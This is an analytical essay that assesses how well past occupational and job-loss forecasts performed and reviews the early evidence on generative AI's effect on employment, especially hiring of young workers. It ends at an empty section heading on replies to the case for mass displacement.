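The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for 2014–24 reports that the bureau correctly projected growth or decline for 86 per cent of occupational groups. This almost certainly refers to the 22 major groups, such as production workers or legal workers, because 19 out of 22 is 86 per cent. The bureau's other counts don't quite fit that figure. It projected that two groups would shrink, and four did. It was therefore right about 20 groups if both of those it named shrank, and 18 if only one did. Perhaps one group with almost no growth was counted as growing in one tally and shrinking in another.

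A score of 86 per cent is only slightly better than predicting growth for every group. That would have scored 82 per cent, since 18 of the 22 groups grew. The score also varies from round to round. For 2012–22 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 77 per cent, which matches 17 correct forecasts out of 22.

The bureau had expected the average occupation to grow by 6.5 per cent between 2014 and 2024, but it grew by 12.9 per cent. The bureau attributes the difference to recovery from the Great Recession and expansion after the pandemic. It compares shares of employment to judge its projection of the job mix separately from that of the total. The benchmark is a naive model in which every occupation keeps its starting share. If an occupation starts with 2 per cent of all jobs, is projected to have 1.8 per cent and ends with 1.5 per cent, the bureau's error is 0.3 percentage points and the naive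 model's is 0.5, so the bureau's projection is more accurate.

By this test the Bureau of Labor Statistics was closer for 475 detailed occupations and the naive model for 345. The bureau's errors across all those occupations add up to 19.6 points, only 7 per cent less than the naive model's 21.1. For the major groups, the bureau was closer for 13 and the naive model for 9, and the bureau's total error was about 17 per cent lower.

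The naive model assumes that the job mix stays the same, so its error also measures how much the mix changed. Each shift counts twice, as a gain for one occupation and a loss for another, so an error of 21.1 points means that about 10.5 per cent of employment shifted between occupations in ten years. A forecast of no change is therefore hard to beat over a decade.

Two thirds of the bureau's error on the major groups came from four of them: management, business and finance, sales, and office support. The share of office and administrative workers fell by about 2.1 percentage points, and the bureau predicted less than a third of that fall. Its forecasts were far better for doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, whose share it predicted to within 0.04 points, and for production workers, where its error was about a third of the naive model's.

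Earlier evaluations had similar results. The handbook for 1990–91 sorted occupations into growth categories for 1988–2000, such as "about as fast as average". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* (2003), 74 occupations were two categories away from the forecast, 49 were three away, 16 were four away and 12 were five away. Five categories is about the distance from "decline" to "much faster than average".

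The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that six very large occupations would all grow at about the average rate. General managers and janitors did, but retail salespeople grew more slowly, office clerks and truck drivers grew faster, and cashiers grew much faster. A wrong growth category did not always mean a large error in the number of jobs. The bureau projected 2.77 million truck drivers and 2.97 million office clerks, and the actual numbers were 3.07 million and 3.19 million.

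*Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005), a study of similar projections that the bureau made in 1989, warns against reading too much into such results. The projections have a single end point, 2000, so they can't show how large the bureau's errors usually are. That year also came at the end of a long boom. Rosenthal, who ran the projections office, separately reviewed the bureau's record and found that it had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time.

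The economist Maxim Massenkoff's working paper *How predictable is job destruction? Evidence from the Occupational Outlook* (2025) avoids the problem of a single end point by comparing forecasts in handbooks from the 1940s to the 1990s with what happened to the jobs later. *Which jobs are future-proofed?* (2026), an episode of The Indicator from Planet Money, an economics programme on the American network NPR, gives the main results. Over the following two decades, the third of occupations with the best outlook grew by 57 per cent and the third with the worst grew by 12 per cent.

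So occupations with a gloomy outlook usually grew slowly rather than disappearing. For a few occupations, the outlook was too optimistic. In the 1940s the handbook predicted that the number of telegraph operators would fall, but probably not sharply enough to cause "heavy, prolonged layoffs".

Much of the handbook's success came from trends continuing. Occupations that had been growing tended to keep growing, so extending past trends would have worked nearly as well. Massenkoff told the programme that the handbook "wins out a little" in a direct comparison. A 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic, where he now works, is slightly harsher, concluding that the official forecasts have pointed in the right direction but added little to a straight-line extrapolation. Beating a forecast of no change is therefore too easy a test of skill, and forecasters should also have to beat a forecast that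 past trends will continue.

### Forecasts that understate the change

Atalay measured the share of the differences in growth between occupations that the bureau's projections explained, a statistic called R². It was 25.6 per cent for 2010–19 and 16.3 per cent for the 2000s. The projections correctly predicted growth in medical jobs and decline in textile production, but the number of statistical assistants fell much more than projected, and jobs looking after animals grew much more.

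Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, found the same pattern more generally. The bureau often gets the direction right but understates the size of the change, and the mix of jobs has changed two to three times as much as it projected. In his most extreme example, the number of data scientists grew by 553 per cent against a projected 23, though some of that growth probably came from employers retitling existing jobs. Heppner also objects that the bureau had no good reason to expect the long decline in secretarial jobs to level off. He wants it to justify any departure from an established trend and to publish a range for each forecast instead of a single number.

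But even an honest forecaster would understate most changes. Suppose the bureau knows that five of ten occupations will lose 60 per cent of their jobs and that the other five will stay level, but cannot tell which are which. Its best forecast for each is a fall of 30 per cent. The five that decline will then fall by twice as much as the bureau forecast.

The size of this effect depends on how much the forecaster knows. If forecasts are right on average, then

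spread of forecasts = √R² × spread of outcomes.

The square root of an R² of 25.6 per cent is about 0.5, so actual changes should vary about twice as much as the forecasts. With an R² of 16.3 per cent, they should vary two and a half times as much. That is close to Heppner's factor of two to three, so his result by itself doesn't show that the bureau is too timid. It would be too timid if the occupations it expected to shrink by 10 per cent shrank by 30 per cent on average.

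A forecast that an occupation will shrink by 10 per cent may be the average of many possible outcomes, some of them severe, but a reader can't tell whether it is from the number alone.

### What Frey and Osborne did

In 2013, *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Journalists, consultants and governments repeated the figure for years. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019), a Melbourne Institute paper, explains step by step where the figure came from.

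Frey and Osborne met experts in machine learning at a workshop in Oxford. They labelled 70 of the 702 occupations for which they had data, choosing those they felt sure about. They read the job descriptions and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do all the tasks, assuming that large amounts of data were available. They labelled 37 of the 70 as automatable.

They then named three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that were still hard for machines: handling awkward objects, creative work and work requiring social skills. To measure these, they picked nine scores from O*NET, a US government database that rates occupations on hundreds of characteristics. The scores included manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They fitted a statistical model to the nine scores and the labels for the 70 occupations, then used it to estimate the probability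 that each of the 702 occupations could be automated.

Frey and Osborne counted every worker in an occupation with a probability of 0.7 or more as at high risk. These occupations employed 47 per cent of American workers in 2010. The cut-off has a large effect on this share. If every worker in a country had an occupation with a probability of 0.71, all of them would be at high risk, but at 0.69 none would.

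Coelli and Borland thought the labels were the weakest part. The group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their listed tasks included advising managers and interviewing staff. The experts had also been told to assume that data would be available, but gathering information is a large part of many professional jobs. People who build a technology may also overrate what it will do. Coelli and Borland noted that O*NET has 246 characteristics that could have been used, and that Frey and Osborne gave little justification for the nine they chose.

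Some of this criticism is now out of date. Coelli and Borland wrote in 2019 that AI would probably not be able to interpret accounts, and language models now do this routinely. Creative work has also been a weaker barrier to automation than Frey and Osborne expected. But the objection that an occupation is more than its most visible task still holds, as the history of radiologists shows.

### Did the automation scores predict anything?

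Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's scores with employment changes between 2013 and 2018. They tested whether occupations with high scores had done worse than the others, not whether jobs had vanished. After they accounted for whether an occupation's work was routine or non-routine, and manual or mental, which were simpler categories that economists had used for years, the scores added no information about employment changes.

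Atalay was more favourable. He found that occupations with high scores had grown significantly more slowly between 2010 and 2019. The scores explained 18.5 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 25.6 per cent for the government's projections. The two partly overlapped, but adding the scores to the projections raised the share explained by 8.3 percentage points, to about a third.

These findings are compatible because Atalay and the Melbourne economists compared the scores with different things. Frey and Osborne's scores contained information that the government's projections lacked, but much of it seems to have been about which jobs were routine, and computers had already been eroding those jobs for decades. In Atalay's data, the automation scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a standard measure of routine work, where 1 is perfect agreement.

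An index can also rank occupations well and still be very misleading about total job losses. If occupations with high scores grow by 2 per cent and those with low scores grow by 12 per cent, the index has ranked the two groups correctly, but no occupation has lost jobs.

### Whether the 47 per cent was a forecast

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They said they were measuring what technology could do over an unspecified number of years, not forecasting changes in the mix of occupations. But they also wrote that high-risk occupations were likely to be "substituted by computer capital relatively soon", and their time frame of 10 to 20 years for automating those jobs also sounded like a deadline.

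Coelli and Borland took a middle position, treating the work as a forecast of the jobs that would be lost if technology were the only influence on employment, so they tested only the ranking. The sociologist Michael Handel, in a 2022 article for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, treated the 47 per cent figure as a forecast of the share of jobs that would disappear within 20 years. He compared it with past job losses and found none on that scale.

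Handel's version is close to how newspapers used the figure, but it is a stronger claim than Frey and Osborne made. Their 47 per cent was an estimate of what machines could do, which can't be scored against employment figures. The forecast that nearly half of American jobs would disappear by about 2033 looks very likely to fail, because employment had grown thirteen years into that period and nearly all the losses would have to come in the remaining seven.

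Something similar had happened with offshoring, the moving of work to other countries. In 2009 the economist Alan Blinder published an estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could be offshored. According to Anthropic's report, most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Atalay combined Blinder's index with another of the same kind and found that the combined index explained only 6.5 per cent of the variation in job growth, about a third as much as the automation scores did.

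### Twenty-seven occupations that writers cited as doomed

Handel also tested the occupations that writers on automation often mention in passing as about to disappear, such as truck driver and cashier. He collected 27 of them from widely cited works on robots and AI, regardless of what had happened to them since. Together they accounted for about a fifth of all American jobs.

Combined employment in the occupations predicted to decline grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, close to the 7.8 per cent the bureau had projected and slightly more than the 6.6 per cent growth in all American jobs. The occupations that Handel thought only the newest technology could threaten, such as fast-food workers, janitors and surgeons, grew by 13.9 per cent. Those that older computer systems had already affected, such as loan officers and cashiers, grew by 2.7 per cent.

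The bureau's total was accurate largely because its errors for individual occupations cancelled out. It expected the number of labourers who move freight and stock to fall slightly, but the number rose by 637,000 as online shopping expanded. It expected 375,000 more retail salespeople, but there were only 22,000 more. For the 26 occupations with comparable figures, the separate errors add up to about 3.3 million jobs, more than the total growth the bureau had projected. The error in the combined total was only about 100,000.

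Five of the 27 had lost more than a tenth of their jobs in the decade before, so they were the likeliest to be disappearing:

| Occupation | Change 1999–2009 | Projected 2008–18 | Actual 2008–18 | Projected 2019–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% | −14% |
| Ticket and reservation agents | −36% | +8% | −21% | −3% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% | −9% |
| Journalists | −20% | −6% | −28% | −11% |
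| Welders | −17% | −2% | −1% | +2% |

The bureau would have come closer for all of these occupations except welders if it had assumed that the next decade would be like the last. It repeatedly expected steep declines to ease, and they mostly didn't. This is better evidence of timidity than Heppner's general finding, although five occupations is a small sample and the figures for 1999–2009 come from a survey that leaves out the self-employed. The last column shows that the bureau expected the declines to ease again.

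Handel thought that AI had little to do with the worst declines. The bureau's researchers blamed the fall in telemarketing mostly on caller ID and "do not call" registers, and much of the fall in programming on offshoring. Some of the fall in programming may also reflect a change in job titles, because employers added about 429,000 applications software engineers while the number of programmers fell by 176,000. A forecast that programmers would disappear would have looked fairly good by 2018, even though the two occupations combined had grown.

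Handel then listed the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018. Only telemarketers and programmers were also among the 27. The rest included data entry keyers, typists, file clerks and sewing machine operators, whose work had been shrinking because of older technology and trade. Writers on automation were mostly concerned with later years, so the comparison doesn't directly test their predictions. But it suggests they were more interested in what new machines could do than in which jobs were already disappearing.

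His evidence on actual employment ends in 2019, before generative AI. It shows that the examples writers used in the 2010s were poor guides to that decade, but it is much less informative about the 2020s.

### How often occupations shrink

Before accepting that a particular occupation will collapse, it helps to know the base rate, meaning how often occupations have collapsed in the past. Handel followed 669 American occupations from 1999 to 2018, a period in which the total number of jobs grew by 17 per cent:

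| Change per decade, 1999–2018 | Share of occupations | Share of jobs in 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Fell by half or more | 3.1% | 1.0% |
| Fell by a quarter or more (including those above) | 15.1% | 9.0% |
| Rose or fell by no more than a tenth | 30.9% | 51.2% |
| Grew by half or more | 8.2% | 2.7% |

About one occupation in seven shrank by at least a quarter per decade. Losing a quarter each decade leaves 56 per cent of the jobs after two decades. These occupations employed only one worker in eleven in 1999, because small occupations change faster than large ones. Among occupations with fewer than 50,000 jobs, 13.1 per cent of the jobs were in ones that shrank this quickly, compared with 4.9 per cent among those with more than 250,000.

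Most occupations are small, so the collapse of one seldom eliminates many jobs. The median American occupation had about 54,000 jobs in 2019, or 0.03 per cent of the total. About 80 occupations lost more than 45 per cent of their jobs between 1999 and 2018, but together they lost 4.4 million jobs, or 3.8 per cent of all jobs in 1999.

A forecaster can improve on the base rate by using what is known about an occupation. The chance of a steep decline is much higher than one in seven for a small, routine occupation that is already shrinking, and much lower for a large, growing one. Predicting the collapse of a large, growing occupation therefore requires better evidence.

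An occupation can also decline without large losses for the people in it. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* used the American handbooks of 1986 and 2018 to identify declining occupations, then followed Swedish workers who had been in them. Between 1985 and 2013 these workers earned, on average, at most about 2 to 5 per cent less than similar workers. Many will have moved to other work or stayed on until they retired. Wages rose for all the broad groups of Swedish workers in the study, so the same decline might cost people more in a country where wages were stagnant.

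The base rate has changed over time. In *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (2025), David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers measured how much the mix of American occupations had changed since 1880. They found that it changed least from 1990 to 2017. It changed much more in earlier periods, largely because many people left farming and, later, factory work. They also saw signs of faster change recently, including a fall of about a quarter in retail sales work within a decade.

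Handel's figures therefore come almost entirely from an unusually quiet period. Someone using them in 1900 would have wrongly thought it very unlikely that farm work would shrink to a remnant. The rate of one in seven per decade is a reasonable starting point if the coming years resemble 1999–2018, but too low if they resemble the first half of the twentieth century.

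## Forecasts that AI will displace workers, and the employment data so far

For about a century, some forecasters have predicted that paid work as a whole would shrink, a much larger claim than that particular occupations would collapse. They have often used arguments that people now apply to AI.

### Earlier forecasts about work as a whole

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that living standards in leading economies would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years. He thought a fifteen-hour working week might then be enough. He was right about living standards, as output per person is now roughly seven times its 1930 level in the United States and more than four times in Britain. Hours have fallen too, but far too slowly to reach fifteen by 2030. American private-sector employees work about 34 hours a week,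 and even German workers, who have some of the shortest hours in the world, average about 26 over the year. Keynes had assumed no important wars and no important growth in population, so on a strict reading his forecast was never tested. But living standards rose as he expected despite the Second World War, so the failure of his assumptions does little to excuse his error about hours.

In 1964 a group of academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers combined with automatic machinery were creating "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". Because they thought jobs could no longer be the main way to distribute income, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income. A national commission that studied the same question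 concluded in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". The commission was right for the next sixty years, and the memorandum's forecast was wrong. American unemployment fell from about 5 per cent in 1964 to 3.5 per cent in 1969, and employment rose from 69 million in 1964 to more than 160 million in the mid-2020s.

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief wrote in 1983 that the role of humans in production was bound to diminish as the role of horses had. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Leontief set no deadline. The United States has added some 60 million workers since he wrote, although labour's share of national income has fallen by several percentage points, which fits a weaker version of his claim. In 1986, Leontief and Faye Duchin published detailed modelling in which they estimated a much milder effect, with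 automation letting the economy of 2000 produce the same goods with about a tenth less labour.

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin forecast a "near-workerless world" in *The End of Work* (1995). He thought that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States. Five years later US unemployment was 4 per cent. World employment has since grown from about 2.4 billion to about 3.6 billion. Rifkin was right that factory jobs in rich countries would keep falling but wrong that services could not absorb the workers.

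Famous failures are a biased sample of forecasts, but the bias matters less for forecasts about mass employment than for those about single occupations. Mass employment has not ended in any rich country, so every past forecast that machines would soon end it was wrong.

### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The best-known recent forecast comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within one to five years. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

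Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, said in mid-2025 that AI would replace "literally half of all white-collar workers" in the United States, but gave no date. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most tasks in jobs such as law, accounting and marketing within 12 to 18 months, which puts his deadline at August 2027. Because Suleyman's forecast is about what software can do, employment figures will not show whether he was right. Amodei and Suleyman both sell AI, so they have a commercial reason to stress its power, though Amodei presents his forecast as a warning to governments.

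Sceptical economists expect much less. Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that firms would profitably automate under 5 per cent of tasks within ten years. He took an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks and assumed that using it would be profitable for 23 per cent of those, which gives 4.6 per cent. The 23 per cent figure came from a study of computer vision, an older kind of AI with different costs, so the result could be far off for language models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the economic effects would take decades. In October 2026 economists at the Canadian bank TD forecast gradual change and called widespread job losses unlikely, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns*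 (2026).

Surveys of experts and employers give results between these positions:

- In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 39 per cent of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 64 per cent of the public.
- Large employers surveyed for the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* expected changes in the economy, including AI, to displace 92 million jobs worldwide by 2030 and create 170 million.
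- French firms expect AI to have a moderately negative effect on their employment over the next three years, as Genre and Parpais (2026) found in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 businesses.

AI researchers' forecasts of when machines could replace workers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2047. When the group asked when every occupation could be fully automated, which should happen at about the same time, the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2116. The 69-year gap suggests that researchers had no settled view about jobs, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

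Some recent statements are more calls for action than forecasts. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI to transform the economy, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

### Amodei's forecast in a form that can be scored

Amodei named a place only by implication, and he said "could", so no outcome would strictly prove him wrong. A version that someone could check would be:

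*By the end of May 2030, the number of Americans aged 22 to 25 working in management, professional, sales and office occupations will have fallen to half its May 2025 level or lower, mainly because of AI.*

This changes his meaning. "Will" is stronger than "could", and he gave no probability. It also uses age as a proxy for "entry-level", although some 40-year-olds start new careers and some 25-year-olds have already been promoted. Headcount is a stricter test than a comparison with other workers.

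If 7 million Americans aged 22 to 25 held white-collar jobs, and half of them lost those jobs and found no other work, unemployment would rise by about 2 percentage points in a labour force of about 170 million. The rate was just over 4 per cent when Amodei spoke, and reaching 10 per cent would take about 10 million more unemployed. Taken together, his job-loss and unemployment forecasts therefore imply heavy losses among older workers as well. A recession not caused by AI can also produce 10 per cent unemployment, as one did in 2009, so reaching that rate would not by itself show that AI was responsible.

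### How researchers score exposure to generative AI

Most studies of AI and jobs use an exposure index, a score for how much of an occupation's work a technology could do or help with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues produced the most widely used index for language models in *GPTs are GPTs*, which first appeared in 2023. They had people and the GPT-4 model judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality. In the usual version, a task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could save that much time, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, its exposure is 0.6.

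An older index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans links kinds of AI, such as image recognition, to the human abilities each occupation needs. Both indexes show where AI could change work, but not whether employers will then need fewer people or more.

The Anthropic Economic Index records how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It separates conversations in which users hand over a task from those in which they work through it with the model, which gives researchers a rough way to distinguish AI replacing workers from AI helping them.

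### Payroll records

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. They ranked occupations by the Eloundou index and divided them into five groups.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 exposed jobs this age group held at the start, 89 remained, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if they had grown as fast as the less exposed jobs. This gap is the study's headline figure, and growth in the less exposed jobs accounts for about half of it. By the same measure,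 it was 15 per cent in July 2025.

The study found no widespread displacement. Employment rose by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the group most exposed to AI. Workers aged 35 to 49 gained about 10 per cent in the two most exposed groups. Young people were no more likely than before to lose or leave an exposed job, but firms hired fewer of them. Their employment fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to Claude, and the pattern weakened steadily with age. Base pay changed little.

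Fortune (2026) recalls that critics responded to the first version, in August 2025, with other explanations. Google economists blamed interest rates, which had begun to rise in March 2022. To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed group with the least exposed one, using a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, and then allowed for other differences between occupations:

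| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home (two measures) | −15.2 and −17.3 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 |
| Interest rates, home working and college share together | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, though the measure relies on how occupations responded to rate changes before 2020. Controlling for education halves the gap, and the last estimate in the table is too imprecise to rule out zero. Schools disrupted by the pandemic may have produced weaker graduates, which would make education a rival explanation. It is also possible that AI is best at the written, teachable knowledge that degrees provide, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own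 effect. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The pandemic also complicates the employment data, because exposed occupations did unusually well when office staff could work from home. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points up to mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped in late 2022, when the gain had gone, but it continued for more than three years afterwards.

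The most serious doubt is whether ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 in the American Community Survey, a large census survey. The survey's margin of error ranges from a 5.5-point gap to a small gain for exposed jobs. ADP's sample has too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants. In a plain summary of the study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the same three economists say the discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration, and they attribute part of it to revised census weights. The estimates that account for each firm's overall hiring show a gap in the same direction but have become more sensitive to the method.

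Even at face value, the payroll figures show a much slower decline than Amodei forecast. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups has fallen by about 3 per cent a year since November 2022. At that pace, it would be roughly 22 per cent below its November 2022 level in May 2030. To halve by then, it would have to fall by about 15 per cent a year from mid-2026.

### National statistics in France, Canada and Denmark

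*Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Banque de France, found that since the end of 2022 employers have cut permanent hires of young people more in jobs where generative AI can most easily do or assist the tasks. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the reduction at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. The study also compared firms and found that total employment at heavy users of AI did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

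Both comparisons have other possible explanations. Fewer contracts are also ending, and when fewer people leave, firms have fewer posts to fill. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and notes that the jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. This makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from any harm that remote work does to beginners. The comparison of firms could hide job losses if the firms that adopted AI earliest were growing faster anyway.

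Adjerad and Vermersch (2026), economists at France's national statistics office, report that employment in the activities most exposed to AI, notably computer programming, began to fall over the past two years while the value those activities produced was rising. The same happened in the United States, and in both countries the decline seems to have fallen on young people entering the workforce. This pattern is harder to attribute to weak demand, which would have cut output as well as jobs, but offshoring or a correction after too much hiring in 2021 could still have contributed.

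Canadian figures show less sign of displacement. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) compared jobs that AI might replace with other jobs, and found that employment generally grew from November 2022 to December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. Mehdi and Frenette note that some of their results continue trends that began before ChatGPT, and they could not separate the effects of AI from those of post-pandemic adjustment, rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States. A later study from the same agency also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

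In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard matched a survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they found that using chatbots had had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours by 2024. Their method could have detected an effect of about 1 per cent. But the study followed people who already had jobs, so it could easily have missed a fall in the hiring of beginners, and it ended before AI agents became common.

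Researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in Britain, beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute. Most of these studies find that any effect so far has come through fewer openings rather than more dismissals. AT&T reduced its switchboard staff in much the same way, mostly by not replacing operators who left. In June 2026 the French Treasury (DG Trésor) judged in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* that empirical studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

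### Testing the exposure indexes

The labour economist Gad Levanon tested two indexes of AI exposure against the US government's occupational figures for 2025, which come from a survey of about 1.1 million workplaces. He measured how fast each occupation had grown compared with the industries that employ it, so that a shrinking industry wouldn't make all its occupations look obsolete. Then he compared the results for 29 groups of white-collar occupations with their exposure scores.

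The correlation between AI exposure and employment change was +0.28 for the Felten index and +0.05 for the Eloundou index. It should have been clearly negative if exposure predicted job losses. With only 29 groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so neither index appears to have predicted employment change here.

Levanon found large changes that the indexes had missed. Between 2015 and 2019, the number of customer service representatives grew by 3.2 per cent a year relative to their industries. Between 2023 and 2025, it shrank by 4.2 per cent a year. The number of information and records clerks went from growing slightly to shrinking by 4.4 per cent a year. Between the same periods, growth among engineers rose from 1.6 to 2.9 per cent. The numbers of lawyers and operations managers also grew faster, although the Felten index rates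 managers and lawyers among the most exposed.

He attributes the pattern to how much of each job an employer can reduce to a procedure with easily checked results. A records clerk's job consists mostly of routine tasks, while a manager also has to persuade people and answer for decisions. That would explain why employment fell among programmers, who mostly write code to someone else's design, but grew among software developers.

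This account fits the figures, but Levanon worked it out after seeing them. Employment of secretaries, a standard example of routine office work, went from decline to slight growth. He explains this, also after the fact, by saying that earlier automation had already removed their routine tasks. A reader of his article objected that many firms had hired too many office staff in 2020–22 and were bound to cut back regardless of what AI could do. Levanon accepts that he cannot date the break to generative AI, and says his results are consistent with technology being the cause but do not prove it. The figures also leave out freelancers, so they count a designer who goes independent as a lost job.

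Levanon's result doesn't necessarily contradict the payroll study, which found a strong pattern with the same Eloundou index. He counted workers of all ages, and people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. He also compared white-collar jobs only with one another, while much of the payroll study's gap is between office jobs and jobs such as building and cleaning.

Levanon also forecast that employment would start to fall within two to three years in three occupations that were still growing or roughly flat: claims adjusters, compensation and benefits specialists, and cost estimators.

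Unemployment records provide another test because, unlike headcounts, they show who lost work. Morgan Frank, Yong-Yeol Ahn and Esteban Moro collected unemployment insurance data by occupation from American states for 2010 to 2020, before ChatGPT was released. In *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2025), they report that no single index of AI exposure predicted unemployment or job separations. A combination of several indexes did much better, which suggests that each captures a different part of the risk, although a model with more inputs usually fits past data better.

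The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in occupations highly exposed to AI had risen since 2019. Unemployed people found it harder to get these jobs, while workers left or lost them about as often as in other occupations. The increase began before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so ChatGPT cannot be the only cause.

### How the US government includes AI in its projections

*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) describes how economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics account for AI in their forecasts. They identify the occupations whose main tasks generative AI can most easily take over, then adjust those occupations' expected shares of each industry's workforce, rather than simply feeding an index of AI exposure into the forecasts. They assume that technology will change the job mix gradually, as it has in the past.

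The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 4.4 per cent fewer claims adjusters and 17.9 per cent more software developers between 2023 and 2033. It expected AI to make developers more productive, but demand for software to grow faster still. Levanon also expects the number of claims adjusters to fall, but thinks the decline will start soon.

The two sources differ more over customer service representatives. The bureau projected a 5 per cent fall over the whole decade, but by Levanon's figures the occupation shrank about 8 per cent relative to its industries in the first two years. His measure is not a plain headcount, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the bureau has a record of predicting that steep declines would ease when they did not.

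### Why AI might differ from earlier machines

People who expect mass displacement usually accept that earlier machines created about as much work as they destroyed. They argue that this depended on people being better than machines at new tasks, an advantage that AI may remove.

Economists describe two effects of a new technology: displacement, the loss of work to machines, and reinstatement, the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines. Reinstatement has been very large. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that roughly 60 per cent of Americans in 2018, and 74 per cent of professionals, worked under job titles that did not exist in 1940. Dial exchanges could connect calls but could not learn other tasks such as typing, so young women who might once have become telephone operators found other work in offices. An AI system that can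 learn a new task as quickly as a person can might take the new jobs too.

AI also affects many office occupations at once. In the past, when one kind of clerical work declined, another was usually growing. If the same software can do bookkeeping, customer service and basic programming, a displaced bookkeeper has fewer similar jobs to move to.

Pay could fall even if people still had work. Suppose an hour of an analyst's work costs $40, and an AI system can do the same work for $3 of computing plus $10 for 15 minutes of the analyst's time to check it. The employer pays $13 instead of $40. If the checking later becomes unnecessary, nobody will pay a person much more than $3 for that hour's work unless they want a person to do it. Horses could still pull a plough after the tractor arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. This is the argument behind Leontief's comparison,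 and it holds even if machines don't take every task, as long as computing becomes cheap and plentiful enough to set the price of most work.

AI is also changing unusually fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024. As of late 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A better AI model reaches its users on the day of its release, whereas dial telephones took more than half a century to reach every Bell exchange.

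### Replies to the case for mass displacement

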